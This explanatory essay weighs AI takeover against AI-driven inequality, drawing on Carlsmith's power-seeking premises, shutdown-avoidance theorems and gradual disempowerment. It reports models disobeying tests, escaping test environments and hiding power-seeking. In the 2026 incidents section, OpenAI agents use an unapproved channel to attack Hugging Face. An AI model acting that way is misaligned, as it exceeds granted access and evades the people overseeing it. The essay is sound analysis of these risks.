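# Will advanced AI dominate humanity, or magnify the differences between people?

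## The two predictions and what each one claims

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes two dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is that it feeds the conflicts people already have, "dividing humanity against itself". Harari calls the resulting frontier the Silicon Curtain, after the Iron Curtain of the Cold War, and imagines rival powers on either side in an arms race so destructive that a small spark could set off a catastrophic war. The other danger is a divide between AI and all of humanity. People everywhere might live inside "a web of unfathomable algorithms" that manages their lives (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's review of the book), and a non-human intelligence might run any totalitarian network that conquered the world. Harari thinks robots shooting people in the streets are unlikely and a distraction from both dangers.

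Many writers share one of these expectations but not Harari's details. Some expect AI to take over so much that people no longer control their lives or societies. Others expect people to stay in charge while AI widens the gaps between them in wealth, power, culture and belief. The Silicon Curtain covers only part of that second expectation, since two hostile blocs can be evenly matched. The Jerusalem Post's reviewer takes the curtain to divide nations that have advanced AI from nations that lack it. That is a stronger claim about inequality than Harari makes in his prologue, where he describes only rival powers.

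### Agency, domination, amplification and levelling

Agency is the capacity to choose aims and affect what happens. A nurse who decides to retrain as a teacher, and does it, exercises individual agency. A town that votes to close its high street to cars exercises collective agency if the vote keeps cars out.

Domination is a state in which AI systems, or whoever directs them, decide what happens and no one else can change it any longer. Suppose a bank's software turns down a mortgage application. The applicant is not dominated if a manager can overrule the software, another bank uses different software, or parliament can rewrite the lending rules. For this one mortgage, domination begins when all of those routes are closed. Delegation differs from domination because it can be reversed. A driver who follows a navigation app into a traffic jam has let the app choose the route, but can take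 back that choice at the next junction.

Amplification means that AI widens existing differences between people or groups. For example, two competing shops buy the same AI service, but the bigger shop has ten years of sales records to feed into it and staff to act on the results, so it pulls further ahead. Levelling is the opposite, where AI helps those who are behind more than those who are ahead. For example, a fluent writer and a weak one apply for the same job. Both draft their letters with a chatbot, and the employer can hardly tell the letters apart.

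### How much influence people hold, and how they share it

Domination by AI is a prediction about how much influence people hold in total, while amplification is a prediction about how they divide it. We can measure the total, H, by listing the hundred decisions that matter most to a society and counting those that a human could still change. Each group has a share, s, of that total, so its influence is H × s, and the shares add up to one. A decision that an AI system makes every day still counts towards H as long as somebody can reverse it.

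If AI dominates humanity, as the first prediction claims, H will fall close to zero and stay there. Amplification means that the shares become more unequal, which implies nothing about H. The invented numbers below show how domination and amplification can combine.

| Case | Decisions people can change (H) | Share of the best-placed tenth | Decisions held by that tenth | Decisions held by everyone else |
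|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 40% | 36 | 54 |
| Amplification alone | 90 | 80% | 72 | 18 |
| Domination by AI alone | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Neither, with some levelling | 90 | 30% | 27 | 63 |

The two predictions can therefore both come true or both fail. When both come true, the best-placed tenth falls from 36 decisions to 8, even though its share relative to everyone else has grown. Looking only at the total can also mislead. If H stays at 90 and the top tenth's share rises to 100%, everyone else has no influence, which is worse for them than the 6 decisions they keep when AI dominates and the shares stay the same.

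Nobody can measure influence this neatly. Some decisions matter more than others, and AI may add new ones, for instance by making a disease curable, so people could control a smaller fraction of what happens and still be able to do more than their grandparents could. The two quantities also aren't independent. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari told the magazine editor Nathan Gardels that a world split between competing systems, as in the Cold War, would make joint action on the dangers of AI very difficult. If he is right, division between people makes it harder for them to keep H high.

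### Who would hold the power

Power could end up with AI systems, with a few people, or with many people in unequal shares, and people who warn about AI often don't make clear which of these they mean. Two people interviewed in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) fear different outcomes. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans), said that building it with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". He worries about takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people they should serve. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown. He thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

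The danger LeCun describes is that a few people rule through AI. In the table's terms, H stays high because humans still make the decisions, but almost nobody has a share in them. This still counts as domination, because everyone outside the small group can no longer change what happens. Amplification leads to this outcome if it goes far enough. The distinction matters in practice because an off switch protects people from an AI system but does little for people whom the switch's owner excludes from decisions.

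*AI sparks hope, fear across fields*, a Hindustan Times report on a conference in India, includes an example of the remaining possibility, many people with unequal shares. The economist Joseph Stiglitz said there that he expects the gains from AI to stay in the United States while AI threatens the software jobs that drove India's growth. Indians and Americans would both still run their own affairs in that future, but with very unequal wealth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke at the same event about benefits such as a personal tutor for every child, assuming people can keep AI under control. Stiglitz's question of who gains depends on much the same assumption, because if people lost control altogether, they would have far less to share.

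Stiglitz's example is economic, and economic differences are the easiest to describe because one person or country has more than another, and AI either widens or narrows the gap. Cultural differences are harder to describe because two groups can drift apart in taste or belief without either being ahead. The opposite of that drift is homogenisation, in which people's writing, tastes or opinions grow more alike because they use the same AI systems. Harari's example of drift, in the interview with Gardels, is social media. Companies set their recommendation algorithms to keep users on the site, and the algorithms promoted hate, fear and greed because those hold attention, though nobody had asked for that. He blames the algorithms for fragmenting American society, a large causal claim that he supports with no measurement in the interview.

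Political differences concern influence, meaning who writes the rules and who can remove the people who write them. Money can buy some of that influence, but economic, cultural and political differences can change independently. Gardels quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who wrote that social media created "a few giants and a million tribes". In that case, ownership became concentrated while culture fragmented. So anyone who claims that AI "increases inequality" or "divides people" needs to specify which differences they mean.

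### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The most capable AI systems, called frontier models, now do much of the work of building their own successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in June that Claude was responsible for more than 80% of the code accepted into its codebase, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026). That figure is self-reported and doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions about what to build. The company's filing for a stock market listing describes successive generations of models speeding one another up in a "closed loop". *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) mentions an Anthropic breakthrough on a famous mathematics problem, and models that some employees at the leading companies think are too powerful ever to release. TVW reports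 that frontier models have also disobeyed instructions during tests and in some cases broken out of the test environment and hacked into real companies. The oncologist Siddhartha Mukherjee told the Hindustan Times conference that an algorithm at his drug-discovery company took two hours to find a place for a drug to bind on a cancer protein, a task that had taken a researcher roughly a decade. But Mukherjee does not yet think AI is reliable enough to speed up clinical trials, and LeCun points to self-driving and robotics, where current systems still fail at routine things that a child can manage.

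### The exchange of November 2026

ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that by September 2026, warnings from inside the industry had revived an old debate about whether AI could escape human control. Two months later, the heads of several AI companies were also arguing about whether people might give that control away.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, treated handing control to AI as a choice. According to EconoTimes, he said on 18 November that people should not willingly let AI decide humanity's direction, even if the systems become far more capable than they are now. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also rejected a "handover" of society, but his essay of 22 November focused on whether people would be able to refuse. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create their successors without human help, and argued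 that this process could eventually outpace people's ability to steer it. A society that fears surrendering control can decide to keep certain decisions in human hands. But if Wang is right, that decision could remain formally in force long after people had lost the means to carry it out, so they would need to act earlier, while the systems are still in development.

On 25 November Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that a common view inside Anthropic favoured giving some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. She describes the reasoning as an extension of the case for self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the software is safer than a human driver, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Similarly, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps unethical. Mills lists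 remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that lean towards this view, including his comment about safety-critical cases in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over". She also reports his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even where they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

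Amodei replied the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length. Defenders of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He argued that even if that were true, no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy and self-determination, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He thus directly answers the self-driving analogy, granting that the machine might decide better but denying that this settles who should govern. He also distinguished governance from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. His view on automating tasks is mixed. He wants limits where AI builds the next generation of AI, and thinks it may make sense to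 slow or stop some uses that destroy jobs too quickly.

None of the company leaders defended handing over government to AI, and the claim that many people at Anthropic want this rests on sources nobody can check. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people who hold it don't always think it's a good thing. It is easy to confuse expecting a handover with wanting one, and Elon Musk's prediction that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives is an expectation. Everyone involved also had a commercial interest. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human agency while offering much the same products as Anthropic. That is a fair point about their incentives, but Anthropic has just filed to sell shares, so it has its own reasons to deny that it wants AI in charge.

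The remaining dispute is whether Amodei's line between tasks and government will hold. Harari gave a reason to doubt it in his interview with Gardels. He said that a corporate tax lawyer alone on the savannah is weaker than any lion, but has enormous power inside the American legal system because the lawyer knows which levers to press. AI systems inside banks, universities and armies are in a similar position. Each decision about a loan, a grade or a bombing target can look like a bounded task, but together these decisions make up a good part of governing. Harari expects "the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators" to be in charge. A company can shut down one faulty system, but no country can shut down all its hospitals, schools and armed forces, so delegation to AI may become irreversible as a whole even if people could reverse each case. Other writers call this kind of slow loss of control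 gradual disempowerment.

Harari compares the problem to pulling the plug on the Industrial Revolution, but the comparison is less discouraging than he makes it sound. No country shut down industry, but many passed laws on factories and pollution, though late and imperfectly. Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, argued similarly in November that enforceable rules matter more than guessing when superintelligence will arrive. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid AI systems to resist shutdown, pursue unauthorised objectives, avoid oversight or behave differently when they detect a test. Such a code would help to keep H high, but it would not decide who controls the AI. Of the people EconoTimes quotes, only the AI scholar Gary Marcus pressed that point. He supports democratic oversight, but said that ordinary people have little say in which potentially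 dangerous AI products companies release.

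## How AI systems could take control against human wishes

Microsoft's draft code would forbid AI systems to resist shutdown, a rule that makes sense only if a system might resist. A system could do so without anyone having designed it to be hostile. The usual argument is that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal can achieve that goal better if people can't interfere, so it acts to stop them. If systems succeeded at this on a large enough scale, the number of important decisions that people can still change (H) would fall almost to zero without anyone having chosen that outcome.

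Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify AI takeover as a misalignment risk, where a system pursues something its developers never intended. They distinguish this from misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and from systemic risks, where harm builds up as institutions come to rely on AI. These risks need different remedies, since arresting criminals, for example, would not stop a system whose well-meaning owner has lost control of it.

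### Carlsmith's six premises

A leading version of the argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He split the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considers AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their models of the world include what they would gain from power over people.

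| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
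| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Takeover is complete at the fifth row, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad it would be. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he should add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all his premises. In May 2022 he revised the total to more than 10%. Changing one or two of the figures is enough to bring the product to about 10%. Doubling the third figure to 80% gives 10.3%. Treating the first two premises as settled, which is easier in 2026 than it was in 2021, gives 9.9%.

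These numbers are one person's guesses, and Carlsmith himself called them unstable and subjective. He also noted that a long list of premises can lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to put a very high probability on anything. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah reported entering his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and getting 3%, which he later corrected to about 4%. Shah was a little more hopeful about remedies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Carlsmith warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, where he works on the constitution for its Claude models, according to Forethought's profile page *Joe Carlsmith*.

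### Capable systems that plan

Carlsmith's first figure was mainly a forecast of how far AI would advance in fifty years, and a good part of that advance has already happened. His second depends on how useful planning is. A customer who wants a finished program rather than a suggestion for the next line needs a system that can divide the job into steps, notice when one fails and try another. Carlsmith left a 20% chance that people would get the same work from narrow tools that, even combined, don't plan. Since then, the large companies have put much of their effort into agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

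The first premise requires only that AI be better than people at some set of tasks that bring power. LeCun's point about self-driving and robotics counts against AI soon matching people at everything, but the premise doesn't depend on that. A system that can't load a dishwasher may still be very good at finding weaknesses in software.

### Goals that differ from the intended ones

Developers make a modern AI system by searching for one that scores well on something they can measure, not by writing a goal into it line by line. They get whatever inner workings happened to produce the score. The measure can be wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of the takeover argument, mentions an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. In another case, developers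 wanted a system to put a red toy brick on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick, so it tipped the red brick on its end.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good measure. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake, and in places with plenty of keys it ignored the chests. Its training had not distinguished collecting keys from opening chests. Developers would like to inspect a system to see which goal it has learned, but even current models are hard to interpret, and a system with bad goals may have reason to hide them.

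Thorstad accepts all of this as evidence that some misalignment will occur, but denies that it shows enough misalignment for a takeover. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. For a takeover, a system has to value something so highly, or people's control over their own lives so little, that it finds disempowering everyone acceptable. The usual examples involve very simple agents, and he thinks language models are different because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

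That exchange is decent evidence of what the model understands, but weak evidence of what a more capable system would do because, as Thorstad himself observes, a system trying to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it. A system can also recite ethical principles without following them, so what matters is whether training ties its actions to those principles.

LeCun sees no reason to build machines with drives such as self-preservation. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. LeCun thinks designers can give AI systems objectives and build guardrails around them. With current methods, however, designers can only train systems towards objectives and can't install them directly, so his answer depends partly on a change in how people build AI, which he advocates. His answer also leaves open whether a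 system could take control without an urge to dominate.

### Why control helps with almost any goal

Staying switched on is useful even to a machine with no fear of death and no ambition, because it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Money, computing power and influence over people are useful in the same way. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes tools, resources and the ability to persuade others among these intermediate goals.

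In Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the intuition became a theorem. They used a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one to another. Each state s carries a reward R(s), and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

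POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it can still occupy. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

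Turner and colleagues proved that when shutdown is a dead end and staying on leaves an agent several states to settle in, most reward functions make it optimal to stay on. In an invented example, a very patient agent must settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is being off. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With a hundred states and a hundred different rewards, the off state would get the highest reward in only 1% of assignments.

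The theorem concerns agents that have already found the best possible plan in a finite world they can fully observe. Training rarely finds the best possible plan in a world as messy as ours. The theorem's count of "most reward functions" also gives every reshuffling of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They only conjectured that agents with the best possible plan would gather resources at other agents' expense, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

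Turner later made the more basic complaint that his own paper treats reward as what a trained system tries to get, when reward is only the signal that shapes the system during training. Similarly, a child praised for reading may grow up to love books, or praise, or neither.

Two later papers narrowed the gap. Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), started from the many goals that would fit the same training rewards, as keys and chests did. They assumed that a system learns one of these goals and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they proved that the system will probably avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They found the same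 tendency in many kinds of decision-maker, provided that changing a setting, such as the reward, can direct them toward different outcomes. Both results still depend on how many goals are possible. A developer has a particular goal in mind and a great deal of data, and neither proof shows how likely that data is to produce a dangerous goal.

Thorstad objects to the theorem's method of counting states. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's method, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland, simply because it contains so many states. Either developers can make AI safe by adding a Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated system will do. The second is surely right, and it damages the original argument about shutdown too. It doesn't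 affect Russell's coffee argument, because a machine that is off can't fetch coffee, however the states are counted.

Thorstad's other, more fundamental objection is that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, let alone enough power to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that something gave him those scruples, and that the previous link in the argument was about whether training will give AI systems equally firm ones. The two links are therefore less independent than they look, because the usefulness of power hardly matters if training instils good enough goals.

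The amount of power available to an AI also matters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a decision-theoretic analysis, defends the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but concludes that this predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power. An AI office assistant with access to one mailbox can gain very little. If the paper is right, good behaviour in modest jobs is limited evidence of how an AI would behave if it could gain enormous power.

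Measurements of power-seeking so far come from routine work. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested frontier models on system administration, which involves running an organisation's computers. The models sought power in 1.82% of tasks, and 40 cases held up after the researchers corrected for errors by the AI model that did the judging. The method easily detected power-seeking when the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, so the low rate probably isn't due to missed cases. The rate is low for a single task, but more worrying for a company that runs thousands of tasks a day.

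Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed the model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The rate of power-seeking behaviour rose from 25.0% before this stage to 46.1% after about 200 steps, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. These results count against any simple claim that reinforcement learning steadily makes systems more power-seeking. But the study covers one family of models and one training method, and a test of behaviour can't show whether the tendency has faded or become harder to see.

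### Why people might fail to correct it

Normally, if a system misbehaves, people notice, switch it off and repair it. Carlsmith gave several reasons to expect this to work. Small failures would serve as warnings before large ones, some systems would have limited reach, and companies have a strong incentive to avoid a trillion-dollar accident, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He still put the chance of such damage at 65%, given the earlier premises, because many actors, some of them careless, will have these systems. Once the careless ones deploy theirs, the others feel pressure to follow or fall behind.

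Developers who penalise an AI system for seeking power can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that because power-seeking often produces results that earn rewards, the penalty may teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. Developers would then see fewer incidents and conclude that they had fixed the problem.

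LeCun expects progress to be gradual, which would let engineers find and fix faults one generation at a time, as they did with aircraft. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting organisations to change how they work to make use of it, and they argue that this last stage is slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Where mistakes can kill people, rules and caution slow adoption further. A system would have to perform reliably in less important settings before anyone gave it consequential decisions, and one that took its instructions so literally that the results were disastrous would fail long before then. Narayanan and Kapoor regard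 deception by AI systems as a serious engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with familiar tools such as monitoring and strict limits on access.

Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, and is one of the better reasons to think takeover is avoidable. But it offers the least protection where developers adopt AI fastest. An AI company can use a new model to write code for the next one, as Anthropic already does with Claude, without waiting for hospitals or ministries to change their habits. Testing in minor settings is also useful only if behaviour carries over to major ones, and the argument about near-absolute power is a reason to doubt that it does.

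Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they did not mean small or predictable. They then wrote a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in which one version ends in AI takeover. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that AI able to do essentially all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. So they disagree mainly about whether such a system is coming soon, and less about what it could do.

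### An advantage large enough to last

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people would keep or recover control even after AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage. His fifth figure is the chance that people would permanently lose control in that case, which he put at 40%. This includes losing control to the combined effect of many systems as well as to a single one.

People often support this step by comparing AI and humans to humans and chimpanzees. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so people should hesitate before creating something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. People also have a say in how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had none in how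 humans evolved.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A capable system gains power only when someone gives it accounts, machines, money or authority. They think people who worry about takeover focus on the growth of capability, which is hard to stop, and neglect the granting of power, which can be regulated.

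Those who fear takeover reply that an AI system has ways to gain power that no human adviser has. It can run far faster than a brain, and anyone with the hardware, including another AI system, can copy it. It might also gain access by persuading people or breaking into computers. People may grant much of this access themselves because doing so is profitable, in which case takeover starts to resemble gradual disempowerment. So Narayanan and Kapoor have identified where safeguards belong, but they haven't shown that anyone will maintain them.

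There is still reason for some doubt, because many things must go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a sequence in which a hazardous process has real effects, spreads, survives attempts to stop it and becomes a catastrophe from which people can't recover. Each step needs its own evidence. They treat severe damage as a much weaker claim than permanent loss, since people live in many places under different conditions and may adapt. They also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can monitor and interrupt. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had spare capacity.

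### The case for near-certain loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more confident than Carlsmith. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die.

One argument that AI could take control starts from the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Training selects for results, but the preferences it produces may be only loosely related to those results. Evolution, for example, selected humans for eating energy-rich food, yet humans invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Nobody could have predicted that from the selection pressure alone. A superintelligence would likewise have preferences that its makers neither chose nor foresaw, and very few possible preferences are best satisfied by a world full of flourishing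 people. People would be using resources that it could put to other purposes, and they might build a rival. It would win any conflict for the same reason that a chess program beats an amateur, even though the amateur can't predict the winning move.

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain because humanity gets only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but with AI they can practise only on systems too weak to take over. They must then rely on those lessons when they first build a system that is strong enough. If the lessons don't transfer, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence and have little faith in better testing.

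Even if we grant the first two premises in Carlsmith's table, the remaining four must average nearly 99% each to multiply to 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the premises shouldn't be treated separately, because a sufficiently intelligent system with the wrong goals would satisfy all of them at once. That is a fair reply about failed correction and lasting advantage, since superior intelligence helps with both, but it gives less support to the claim about goals. Because developers can't specify exactly what a system will want, it will probably want something slightly different, but it doesn't follow that the difference will be fatal. Thorstad's distinction between degrees of misalignment has most force here.

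Pointing to well-behaved models doesn't help critics of Yudkowsky and Soares much either. The two can reply that these systems couldn't win if they tried, so their conduct is poor evidence about systems that could. But the same reply would protect the theory from almost any good news, and near-certainty should rest on more than that. Their argument gives good reason to consider loss of control a serious possibility with methods like today's, but not to be 99% confident in each step.

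### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of cyber skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its account in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

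This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents were trying to do well on a test and took outside access without permission because it looked useful for that. Their behavior also weakens the hope that understanding human wishes will keep a system within them, since a current language model can explain why one shouldn't break into another company's computers.

Correction worked, but it came late, because the people who could stop the agents didn't know they needed to until a week after the attack ended. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI says it found on the 20th that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

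The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs that August, or about one for every six runs. That rate is much higher than the 1.82% in *SysAdmin*, but the two sets of tests used different tasks and counted different things, so they can't show that the problem is growing. An unsanctioned action also isn't necessarily a bid for power. For example, an agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone may gain nothing from it.

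These cases make Carlsmith's fourth premise easier to believe, since deployed or nearly deployed systems sometimes gain access that nobody intended them to have, though the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. They provide almost no evidence for his fifth premise. Lasting control would require systems that keep running after their owners try to stop them, keep their hardware and money, and withstand a response from governments as well as from one company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept up their attack for three days, and METR's explanation of their goal doesn't extend beyond the test.

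## How people could lose control without a takeover

People could also lose control to AI systems that, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, do only what their owners ask. If every company and ministry replaced its staff with cheaper AI systems, then after a few decades the institutions that people live under might no longer need people and might stop serving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this slow process could end in a loss of influence as permanent as a takeover.

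Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Their answer is partly that people control these institutions deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly that the institutions depend on people. A mine owner who cares nothing for his miners still has to keep them fit enough to dig. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever gone without it. AI would weaken this dependence, and with it some kinds of deliberate control, since a strike or a boycott only hurts an institution that needs the people taking part.

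People could lose control this way only if AI keeps improving until it outperforms them at most of the work institutions need. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled at systems that work well only alongside a skilled person, institutions would still need skilled people.

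### The economy

Companies need people as workers and as customers. Workers spend their wages, and their choices determine what other companies make. AI can replace workers, including the managers who choose suppliers, approve loans and decide where to build. A company then has less reason to pay people, train them or put up with their demands.

Companies still have a reason to please customers who have money to spend, but most people get that money from wages. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to trade more and more with one another in land, energy, computing power and robots, until much of the economy could run without ordinary consumers. Production would then serve whoever still had money, such as a state that wants territory or a billionaire who wants to settle Mars.

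This would affect the state through its tax receipts, and through lobbying by companies that could far outspend their former employees. It would also affect culture, through whoever pays for newspapers, films and online platforms.

### Culture

A song, a recipe or a religion lasts only if people take it up and pass it on. This has been a rough safeguard, because customs that ruin their followers tend to die out. Columnists and filmmakers also have to live in the society they help shape. AI can replace writers and performers, and even the friend who recommends a book. Producers then have less reason to care whether their work is good for anyone. A system can test thousands of versions of a video and keep the one that holds attention longest, without a human author who might be ashamed of the result.

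Culture also shapes what people want, so a change in culture affects what they buy and how they vote. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI's influence on culture, argues that this makes losing control of culture harder to resist than losing economic or political control. People notice when they lose a job or a vote. If AI gradually changes their tastes and values, they feel that they have changed their own minds, so they see nothing to protest.

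This worry is serious but hard to test, because it treats people's contentment as a possible symptom. It also goes too far if it means that people can't notice at all. Many people who use social media every day complain about what it has done to them and their children, and some campaign for laws against it.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even a government that doesn't hold free elections has some reason to keep its population healthy and educated. This dependence also limits repression, because a ruler who wants to clear a square of protesters needs police officers who will obey. AI could supply the revenue and do the office work, and with robots and drones it could do much of the fighting. Governments would then have less reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, or to fear their anger. A ruler could exploit this, but Kulveit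 and colleagues think citizens could lose influence even if nobody tried to take it from them.

Elections would continue but might decide less. AI systems might draft laws, apply them and advise ministers on changing them, until the rules became too complicated for citizens or their representatives to understand without help. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes the result as a state that works well but has no means of democratic participation.

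The state also enforces contracts and property rights, funds schools, and regulates broadcasters. If it becomes less responsive to people, they lose protection in the economy and in culture too.

### A worked example

In an invented country, the government raises 100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages. Over twenty years, AI takes over most paid work. The companies that own the AI make enormous profits, which the government taxes.

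| Source of revenue (billions a year) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 12 |
| Taxes on spending | 25 | 18 |
| Taxes on company profits | 15 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 120 |

The government is now richer and has more to spend on people who have lost their jobs. But it gains less when its citizens do well. Take a training scheme that costs 100 million. Before the change, it raises wages by 400 million over the trainees' careers, and a 30% tax returns 120 million to the government. Afterwards, employers can use AI for most of the jobs the scheme prepares people for, so it raises wages by only 50 million and returns 15 million. A finance minister who thinks only about revenue will cut the scheme and spend the money on power lines for data centres.

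Strikes also become much less effective. If everyone stops work for a month before the change, the government loses 5 billion in wage taxes, or 5% of its revenue, and companies stand idle. After the change, it loses 1 billion, less than 1% of its revenue, and the AI keeps running. If three companies pay all the profit taxes in equal parts, each pays 30 billion, so any one of them can threaten to take away a quarter of the budget by moving abroad.

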